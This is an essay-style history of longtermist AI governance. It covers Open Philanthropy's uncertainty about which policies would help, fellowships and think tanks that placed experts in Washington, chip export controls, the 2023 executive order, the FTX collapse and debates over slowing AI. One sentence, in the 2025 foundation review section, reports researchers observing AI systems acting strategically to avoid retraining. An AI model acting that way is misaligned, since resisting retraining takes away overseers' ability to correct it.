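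Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed, for example, about whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, possibly because more people had joined the discussion. People working on biological risks had found it easier to settle on a strategy. Several researchers, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify strategy for AI, but he wasn't sure they had made much difference. The work he had found most informative included forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, CSET's studies of how the world makes its chips, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*.

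This is evidence from inside the foundation that *r* was low, at least if the answer had to come from research alone. Waiting then made sense only if the opportunity to act was very likely to survive or grow. Muehlhauser had some reason to expect this, because he thought the most important decisions might come during an "AI crunch time", which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He also expected events to clear up some of what research could not, by showing which kind of future was coming. He therefore advised readers to spend years earning credibility in government or industry, and to keep studying the problem, so that they could help when the time came.

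It was a reasonable plan for a crunch time in 2045, but much less so for one in 2025, the early end of his range. Few people who started a government career in 2021 would have much authority within four years. He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch time began, when they would be hard to recognise.

Muehlhauser's use of disagreement as evidence is also open to question. Experts can disagree strongly about a law and still, taken together, have good reason to think it would help. He accepted that Open Philanthropy didn't need a consensus before spending a lot of money on a goal, but he thought the experts disagreed in this case because the underlying questions were hard to answer.

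### A policy practitioner disagrees

Weeatquince, who had drafted the plan for a technology regulator modelled on Britain's nuclear inspectorate, replied in the comments on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Weeatquince agreed that the field lacked clear goals but was surprised to read that several people had tried to find some and that the work was very hard. In weeatquince's experience, almost nobody had tried, and the work wasn't especially difficult.

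Longtermists' publications showed little sign of such work. A serious attempt should have produced lists of possible goals, descriptions of several plausible futures, and exercises in which people act out a crisis. weeatquince had also asked people at several institutes, including FHI's governance team, CSET and FLI, where the gaps in research were. They repeatedly answered that nobody was working out which policies to pursue, or that this was a job for some other organisation.

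weeatquince had then made progress alone, starting from the goal that the people with power over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when a crunch time came. This goal led to specific policies. For example, armed forces should be clear about who is responsible when they buy AI software, and any regulator should employ experts and judge companies by results. weeatquince doubted that many longtermists would object, and wanted them to copy the methods of planners in fields such as forestry and risk management, who also make decisions that last for decades.

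Muehlhauser answered two days later that little of this work was happening at any one time, but that people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disagreed even about goals like making governments generally wiser about AI, though some critics thought such goals unimportant rather than harmful.

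That last remark reveals a second reason for turning down policy work. A $1 million grant that is certain to produce 10 units of benefit has no sign uncertainty, but each unit costs $100,000, twice as much as in Muehlhauser's risky grant. A funder with a high standard will reject the risky grant because of its risk and this one because its benefit is too modest. Many practical reforms are modest in this way, including several that a civil servant would recommend at once. A foundation looking for very large effects could easily conclude that there was nothing to fund, even when someone who worked in government saw plenty to do.

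The two were partly talking about different kinds of work, as weeatquince suspected. But private research is a poor way to resolve such a disagreement, because outsiders can't correct it or build on it, and weeatquince evidently didn't know it existed. weeatquince was still surprised by the lack of progress and asked for more of the work to be made public.

### The 2022 survey

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more systematic attempt to find out what people in the field believed. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders, sent a survey to 229 people whom it had reason to consider knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. It received 107 replies. According to MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, it covered five subjects:

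- Each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good results.
- How they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals.
- Which other goals they would suggest.
- How likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.
- When they expected transformative AI.

The survey defined an intermediate goal as something more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Its example from global health was to develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

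MichaelA and MaxRa left the findings out of their public announcement, so it gives no figures for which goals people supported, which they thought might do harm, or how they divided over regulation. A legislator couldn't learn from it whether specialists thought regulating AI would help. MichaelA and MaxRa put a summary in a separate folder, along with a policy on how readers may share it. At first people had to ask for access, and MichaelA approved every request, usually within a day. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the balance of risks and benefits looked different by then, but kept the sharing policy.

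The survey went only to people whom Rethink Priorities already associated with longtermist AI governance, so it could not show what other experts thought. Fewer than half of them replied. If 64 of the 107 respondents (about 60%) supported a goal, for example, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28% to 81%, depending on the views of the 122 people who didn't reply. Many of those invited had also probably received money from Open Philanthropy, because the field was small and Open Philanthropy dominated it.

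OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the survey period ended. One of the survey's organisers later wrote that this and other events had created opportunities for new policies, so the list of goals might seem oddly incomplete. Two training programmes still used the report as an introduction to the subject.

In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues openly published *New Survey*, a smaller survey on a different question. They asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies developing AGI should do, and found overwhelming support for many precautions, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders audit the systems. This suggests that by 2023 experts could agree on what a good law might contain. It doesn't show that Muehlhauser had been wrong about laws, because it is easier to agree that companies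 should take a precaution than that a government should force them to. Muehlhauser had moved in the same direction in April 2023 with *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which listed measures but warned that any of them might still do more harm than good.

### The foundation looks back

In 2025 two of the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, reviewed its record in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 about whether regulation and faster progress would help or hurt. They wrote that the field had been so new that there were few obvious things to do, so the foundation had paid for academic research, new institutions and training. It had funded many people who disagreed with each other about the risks and the remedies, which they considered a strength.

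Berger and Oehlsen thought four things had changed. AI had advanced quickly. The heads of the leading companies now said publicly that it might cause a catastrophe. Researchers had observed AI systems behaving in ways that people had long feared, such as acting strategically to avoid retraining. And governments, especially those of the United States and China, had come to see AI as an area of competition. Berger and Oehlsen were still substantially uncertain about how different policies would affect the risks, but they now wanted to try several approaches and adjust as they learned. They thought governments could and should already be using many of their powers to reduce the worst risks.

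The foundation now divided its work into three parts. The first aimed to make it easier for people outside the companies to see what AI can do, through tests, forecasts and journalism. The second covered technical and political safeguards, and the third covered training people and building institutions. Berger and Oehlsen named two political safeguards they considered valuable, California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, both proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices. They added that the foundation had funded only some of the work they listed. They also remained sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks, and wanted AI safety to stay out of party politics.

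The changes they described are good reasons to take the danger more seriously, but they don't answer Muehlhauser's original worry that strict rules in America and Europe would help less careful countries. Competition with China strengthens that worry, and Berger and Oehlsen themselves thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. A better answer may be that some rules could do much less harm than others. A requirement to explain safety precautions publicly costs a large company very little, so it is unlikely to drive AI development abroad.

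The foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving, also issued a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It covered work on government policy, international agreements and law, including liability, which Flynn had listed among his open questions in 2017. Policy proposals had to be detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out. Applicants had to identify the main ways their project might go wrong, but projects did not have to be free of risk. The foundation expected to give more to AI governance in 2026 and planned to spend more staff time looking for important gaps itself.

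Coefficient Giving's total spending on AI safety was growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates it at about $400 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026, though the digest's compiler warns that many of its figures are best guesses. By the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving was recruiting people in Washington to work on American AI policy.

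## Placing experts in government instead of lobbying it

Open Philanthropy could not say which laws would help, but it could still pay to train people who might one day write them. From about 2017, career advisers in the community recommended that recruits study AI and policy, take a job in a think tank or an agency, and earn officials' trust by working on questions officials already cared about, such as drones or driverless cars. The plan was for them to be senior enough to help governments act once researchers had worked out what to do about advanced AI. Carrick Flynn's advice to seek influential positions fitted this plan.

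### Two hundred careers for twenty senior posts

Brundage gave the reasoning in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* while he was a researcher at FHI. The career charity 80,000 Hours published the guide shortly before Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about it that June in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

He sorted the work into research, jobs inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting other people. He thought research was worth more than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate, but that advocacy might become critical later if a solution needed many people's support. He advised readers who preferred practical work to aim for the most influential relevant post they could get. Since nobody could tell which office would matter, he also advised them to build general skills and be ready to move when power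 changed hands.

Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work concerned the highly capable systems of the future. He thought work on those systems was more valuable, but he expected many readers to start on nearer-term problems, which would give them skills and credibility. He also warned that telling officials AI would bring a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, might make an arms race more likely, and that sensational claims might discredit the whole field.

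Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' specialist on AI policy careers, made the case to Americans two years later in the charity's *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023). He argued that at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in advanced AI, and that each should have someone who understood it. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, filling 20 of them takes 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 people.

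The 10% was an assumption, but 80,000 Hours had a rough way to check it. It estimated that federal employees in Washington spend an average of 6% of their careers in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. Nobody spends a whole career there, so the chance of ever getting in must be higher than 6%. If those who get in stay for a third of their careers, for example, the chance is 18%. But the 6% may be too high. 80,000 Hours also counted about 12,000 people in that service and in political posts, out of 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which would make the average closer to 3%.

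80,000 Hours expected most people on this path to have little effect, because so many things had to go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, a 20% chance that an important decision then comes to that office at the right time, and a 50% chance of knowing what to do. The chance of all three is 1%, so about two of every 200 entrants would succeed, and the plan makes sense only if those two can do an enormous amount of good.

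Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting useful ones. This is one of the better arguments for entering government without a policy agenda, since an official can often recognise a bad idea before anyone has found the best one.

The charity also advised readers who could get a policy job at a leading AI company to choose it over a similarly senior post in Washington. The companies mattered more to AI in the short run, and moving from one of them into government would be fairly easy. The advice was sensible for someone who wanted to learn about AI, but it also meant that people who later helped to regulate the companies might have worked for them.

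Jason Matheny had told effective altruists much the same in a 2017 speech, when he was running IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, he said that even people in "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". He added that contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside.

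### CSET, the fellowships and RAND

Matheny then did most of what he had recommended. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he gave to a congressional committee, lists work at Oxford and IARPA, the founding of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and a post leading White House policy on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became head of RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks.

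Open Philanthropy paid for much of this network. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Politico's Bordelon (2023), reports many of the sums. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds a later gift from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's other foundation. The later gifts to RAND appear in the foundations' own records, including Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

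| Recipient | What it offered | Gifts |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Research and advice on technology and national security | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Salaries for fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group; $11.8 million in 2023 |
| RAND | Research on AI and biosecurity, and training in technology policy | $5.5 million, $10 million and $10.5 million in 2023; $2.5 million in 2024; $2.5 million in 2025 |

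Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND come to $31 million, and Matheny could decide how to spend them. The funder doubted its own judgment about laws and was relying instead on the judgment of someone it trusted. It said it was impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

Open Philanthropy also supported people earlier in their careers. It made grants for Allan Dafoe's research at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and for his Centre for the Governance of AI in 2020. The centre trained many of the field's researchers, and left Oxford in 2021 to become independent. The foundation paid for scholarships and funded 80,000 Hours every year from 2018 to 2020.

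Open Philanthropy started the Horizon fellowships as its own programme, sending a first class of 15 people to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, then co-founded Horizon in 2022 to run the programme separately. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a US law, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

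### Chip controls

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show how Ben Buchanan, one of the CSET researchers behind the controls on chip exports to China, joined the Biden administration. Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought him in from CSET under the 1970 law to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, not Open Philanthropy.

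The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Matheny's role is harder to establish because he had left the White House before the government issued the controls in October 2022.

Critics infer from the money that donors influenced policy. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep restricting chip exports. But the Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. Even if nobody gave him instructions, funding a think tank makes it more likely that people with certain opinions will be available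 when a government is hiring.

The evidence about Horizon's fellows is thinner. Horizon's own profiles describe one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so any link is speculative.

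### The 2023 executive order

RAND contributed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but accounts differ on how much. In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz relied on Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That section required NIST, the government's standards agency, to develop safety standards, and companies to report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models.

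A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked. Shortly before the order came out, Matheny had told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had informed both new export controls and an executive action due the following week. These statements can all be true if his staff did the drafting. They show that RAND helped with the order but don't identify which sentences it wrote.

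Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This shows that Alstott and the White House agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Cruz opposed the order and accused RAND of helping the government censor Americans, so his letter is useful for its account of the documents but unreliable about people's motives.

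President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. People inside an administration can get a rule written quickly, but they can't give it the protection of a law. Passing a law usually takes the public and legislative support that advocates try to build.

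### The British AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, employed people from the same circles. Jade Leung, who had noticed the gap in Flynn's 2017 post, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Her career is close to the one 80,000 Hours recommended. Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no names or documents to support this.

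The institute's first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, published an alarmed essay about AI in the Financial Times in April 2023. Two months later, the government appointed him to lead the taskforce that became the institute. His case suggests that warning about AI publicly could also get a person into government, at least after ChatGPT's release.

### Seeking power before knowing what to do with it

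Some rationalists disliked the strategy because it meant seeking influence before knowing what to use it for. One of them recalled in 2023 that he had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because he knew of no policies that seemed likely to help. He was bothered that effective altruists were keen to get into powerful positions without admitting to themselves that they had no policies to propose. He thought better of those who could say plainly that they were gaining influence first and trusting their future selves, or other people, to work out how to use it.

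He also worried that many earnest young people deferred to whoever had high status in the community because they could not judge for themselves which work reduced the risk from AI. They might then spend years gathering money and influence for leaders whose plans they had never examined. The community had already misplaced its trust in Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and defrauded its customers.

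Brundage had acknowledged the gap in 2017, and his advice was meant to prepare people for policies that didn't exist yet. In the best-documented case, people at CSET had argued for chip controls before they had the power to impose them. The criticism applies better to a 23-year-old who joins a senator's office with a general concern about AI and no proposal. But senators don't hire aides to carry out private plans, and an aide who knows something about AI may still improve a bill.

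Timing was a more practical weakness of the plan. Brundage had expected that practical work on long-term AI policy wouldn't become especially critical for years, and it became urgent about six years later. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, called his old guide "basically obsolete". His impression was that the field had too few senior researchers who could lead work and train others, and more junior applicants than jobs, because people hadn't had enough time to gain experience. He also thought many policy papers came out too early to help any particular decision-maker, or after the decision had been made. By 2023 the plan had put a few people like Matheny in senior positions, but most of its recruits were still in junior ones.

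### Politico and the charge of a hidden network

Most people outside the community first heard of the strategy on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico identified more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

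Some critics objected to the fellows' supposed priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also thought that licensing would protect the biggest companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to pay attention to AI only once, which would make any distraction damaging.

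Others objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

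Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. However, Bordelon found that an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. A source close to Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and that a few had published essays against its more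 apocalyptic arguments.

The charge that the network served AI companies is weaker, though it did have ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, Matheny was a trustee of a body that oversees the company, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that strict rules for the most powerful models would cost rich companies the most. Other experts doubted the second claim, because a rich company can afford a licence that keeps out its rivals. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June, so people in the network were not simply promoting what the company wanted. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment in Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

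The word "hidden" is also only partly fair. In Fortune's newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story as one of influence wielded "covertly", but Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Still, a voter who read a senator's bill would not have known who paid the aide who worked on it, and some of the work was deliberately quiet. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first big grant to RAND, Alstott emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. Even so, sharing a draft law with that many congressional staff is very close to lobbying.

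*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees worried the organization had become a way to put the movement's ideas into policy. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings.

Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown so fast because Congress and the agencies had very few people who understood AI. Zwetsloot hoped that governments would one day employ enough experts of their own to make programmes like Horizon unnecessary.

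### What an insider can say

Members of the community argued among themselves about discretion in late 2023, after staff of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, accused many people in the field of lying about how worried they were. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ discussed the accusation in a written exchange, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had since moved to Washington.

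OliviaJ had once agreed with Conjecture but had become more sympathetic to people in government. Congressional staff said that talk of extinction would be poorly received, and OliviaJ had heard secondhand of an office that took someone less seriously after they raised it. The risk of extinction also takes a long time to explain, so in a short meeting it was tempting to mention it briefly and concentrate on dangers that were easier to grasp, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

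OliviaJ thought such a meeting could mislead an official even if every statement in it was true. The official would get the wrong idea of what the speaker considered most important. They would also have no reason to consider drastic measures, because calm phrases about balancing innovation and safety don't sound like someone "who thinks we all might die". A strategy designed to win officials' trust could therefore leave them unaware of its members' main concern.

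habryka accepted that nobody can explain everything in every meeting. He objected to people who concealed their connections. He had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that colleagues recruited others from the movement into important posts, asked them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked. OliviaJ had met a milder form of this outside Washington, where a few people in AI governance had said they would play down their friendship if anyone asked, and wanted OliviaJ to do the same.

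OliviaJ and habryka disagreed about how much privacy is reasonable. OliviaJ thought that effective altruism had some undeserved stigma, that journalists could be hostile, and that people need not volunteer an association that others would misunderstand. habryka would excuse active concealment only where the truth would provoke a seriously unreasonable reaction, as with gay people in an intolerant society, and he thought the movement no longer had that excuse after FTX. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for a law on cryptocurrency trading that habryka believed would have given Bankman-Fried a near-monopoly, and habryka couldn't clearly distinguish those methods from the ones other effective altruists used in Washington. He feared a reaction like the McCarthy era's hunt for communists if the public discovered a close-knit group with unexpected power in government.

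OliviaJ's rule was to answer honestly when asked about a connection and not to ask anyone else to hide it, but to feel free not to bring it up. This is workable in private life but less adequate for an official, because people can only ask about a connection if they already suspect it.

habryka's example of evasion was Matheny, who had answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely an AI apocalypse was and how soon it might come. The answer could also have been sincere, since experts disagreed widely about both. And Matheny had not avoided the subject altogether. In 2023 he recommended licensing and other measures against long-term AI risks to a House committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott told senators about existential risk that September, and Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". So people in established institutions could speak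 plainly, at least once ChatGPT had made the subject respectable. By 2025, under a president who wanted AI to advance quickly, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI.

The exchange is largely hearsay, and neither speaker named the people who had asked for secrecy. But their difficulty in saying more is itself evidence of that secrecy. habryka wanted someone to publish an account of the movement's work in Washington that named people and organisations. He doubted he could write it, because he had promised to keep too many secrets and expected to make enemies. OliviaJ shared his fear of making enemies, and also worried that such an account might make it much harder for good plans to succeed.

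Both were still glad that Politico had published its articles, though OliviaJ wished that people in the movement had told the story first. OliviaJ thought the exposure had so far done very little to obstruct their work, and hoped this would persuade others to be more open. Politico had not yet reported on RAND's part in the executive order. Cruz cited that later reporting in September 2024 when he demanded RAND's records.

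## How the restraint broke down in 2022 and 2023

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn advised people who worried about AI not to lobby until research had shown what to ask for. A month later, in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against delaying safety work itself. He was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for such work to be useful yet, and who seemed to assume that some future event would make it clear when to start.

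### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Nobody reacted in five of the eight groups of three, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

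He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Impressive new systems would appear, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant. No sign short of an actual AGI would make it common knowledge that AGI was near and that it was acceptable to act. Even inventors misjudge how close a technology is. Two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

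He was urging people to start technical research, not to lobby. But the essay contained a pessimistic view of institutions, which he called the law of continued failure. A country incompetent enough to make a huge and obvious mistake, he wrote, is not competent enough to correct course after the resulting disaster. Nate Soares's 2022 argument about warning shots had the same logic.

Critics later treated the essay as a failed forecast. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) listed that year's open letters, congressional hearing, British summit and American executive order, and pointed out that all of them had come while AI was still relatively harmless. He argued that much thinking about AI risk had wrongly assumed that humanity would not pay attention.

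Events in 2023 partly contradicted Yudkowsky's essay. He had written that there would never be a time before the end when people could see it was fine to talk about AGI being imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". By the middle of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of extinction, and a prime minister could discuss it without embarrassment. But his claim that the signs would remain arguable held up that year, since experts still disagreed about how close AGI was and what to do about it. He also allowed for a general panic, though he expected it to come by coincidence and rest on terrible reasoning.

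Barnett's criticism applied better to a 2011 debate, which he also quoted. In it, Yudkowsky imagined a small team building an AGI in a basement, followed by an intelligence explosion within weeks or hours. Society would have had little to react to in that scenario. In 2023, AI companies were instead releasing steadily better systems to millions of people.

Katja Grace had made the more accurate forecast two years earlier. She expected concern about AI to grow as evidence accumulated, discussion spread and a few brave people risked embarrassment by speaking early, which is roughly what happened. Grace (2021) also doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sat through an alarm as well as the smoke. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had been unusually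 reluctant to leave.

### Flynn's campaign and the fall of FTX

Flynn himself made one of the biggest breaks with the old caution in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, when he ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon, where he had grown up. Many effective altruists openly worked to get him elected. The campaign is weak evidence that they were ready to campaign about AGI, though, because his main issue was preventing pandemics.

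Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. His super PAC, which could spend unlimited money on elections if it didn't coordinate with the candidate, spent $11.4 million to support Flynn. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) called this a record for one PAC backing a House primary candidate. Two other groups that supported Flynn had also taken Bankman-Fried's money, and one disclosed it only after the vote. Individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 more, by one member's estimate.

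Flynn came second of nine with 13,052 votes, half as many as the winner, state representative Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the cost at more than $1,200 a vote while officials were still counting. $14 million in spending works out to about $1,070 a vote on the final count.

Supporters were surprisingly optimistic after Carrick Flynn's defeat. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the defeat to avoidable weaknesses. Flynn had few local allies, had only recently moved back to Oregon and had voted in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. The writer guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists could have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a local community and practised speaking.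 The writer also noted that opponents attacked the cryptocurrency money behind Flynn but ignored effective altruism, even though he had published on superintelligence with Nick Bostrom.

Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, gave a less flattering account in the comments and thought the discussion lacked basic knowledge of the local campaign. Voters had seen Flynn's advertisements constantly and still couldn't tell what he had done or wanted. According to federal records, fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, compared with more than 750 who gave to Salinas. Greenough also objected that his super PAC's misleading attacks on Salinas made government look corrupt, which would make people less willing to trust it with a pandemic. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) also reported that Flynn's priorities had struck many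 Oregonians as far-fetched, even during a pandemic.

Two months later, forum member iamasockpuppet (2022) argued against running candidates at all in *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*. The writer doubted that a newcomer could have got the White House's pandemic plan through Congress, since only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the most recent full Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The writer also argued that almost all effective altruists lived in districts where only a Democrat could win, so a movement that ran candidates would become a faction of one party and lose its ability to work with the other. The writer preferred to influence politicians already in office, and quoted Robin Hanson's advice to pull the rope sideways. Others replied that individuals could run as ordinary politicians, preferably as Republicans, without committing the movement,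 and that such efforts would take decades to produce results.

The warning about parties was sound, but neither side had considered that the main donor might be a criminal. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and two of his executives admitted making illegal political donations. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* reported that many pandemic projects lost their funding overnight and that some organisations cut ties with FTX. Politicians hurried to give away money they had taken from him. He had talked of spending perhaps $1 billion on the 2024 elections, so the movement also lost the chance to become one of the largest funders of American election campaigns.

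FTX's fall did less damage to the movement's influence on AI policy. In late 2023 an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington, quoted anonymously in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, complained that effective altruists were getting policymakers to accept the danger of extinction through sheer repetition. Open Philanthropy's money had not come from FTX, and its fellows were already in their jobs. But anyone who wanted to discredit them could now mention Bankman-Fried.

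### Grace's case for slowing AI down

On 22 December 2022 Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on the AI Impacts site. She found it odd that people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI thought it absurdly ambitious to coordinate many people to stop a dangerous one. She tentatively supported trying to slow AI down, but she mainly asked people to consider it as seriously as they considered technical research.

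She had been collecting reasons for dismissing the idea for months, and answered many of them:

| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Careful developers would slow down and careless ones would win | If building AI is likely to kill everyone, nobody gains by building it first |
| It is nearly impossible to convince people of the danger | The median AI researcher in surveys already gave a 5–10% chance of extinction, and strangers often found the worry natural |
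| It would betray friends in the AI companies | Those friends don't want to destroy the world either, and have no right to endanger it |
| It would gain only a year or two | One year gives eight billion people time to act, and public opinion can change quickly |
| Regulators don't understand AI | Ignorant rules slow things down perfectly well |
| Faster progress now may be safer, for example because it is smoother | This might be true, but nobody has settled it |

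She also suspected motives that people were less willing to defend. She thought some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, and some loved technology and hated to sound like Luddites.

Her answer about regulators is clever because it accepts the community's low opinion of governments and uses it as a reason for hope. The argument holds only if slowing all AI work is useful in itself. Regulators who don't understand AI could also write rules that delay safety research or exempt the most dangerous work.

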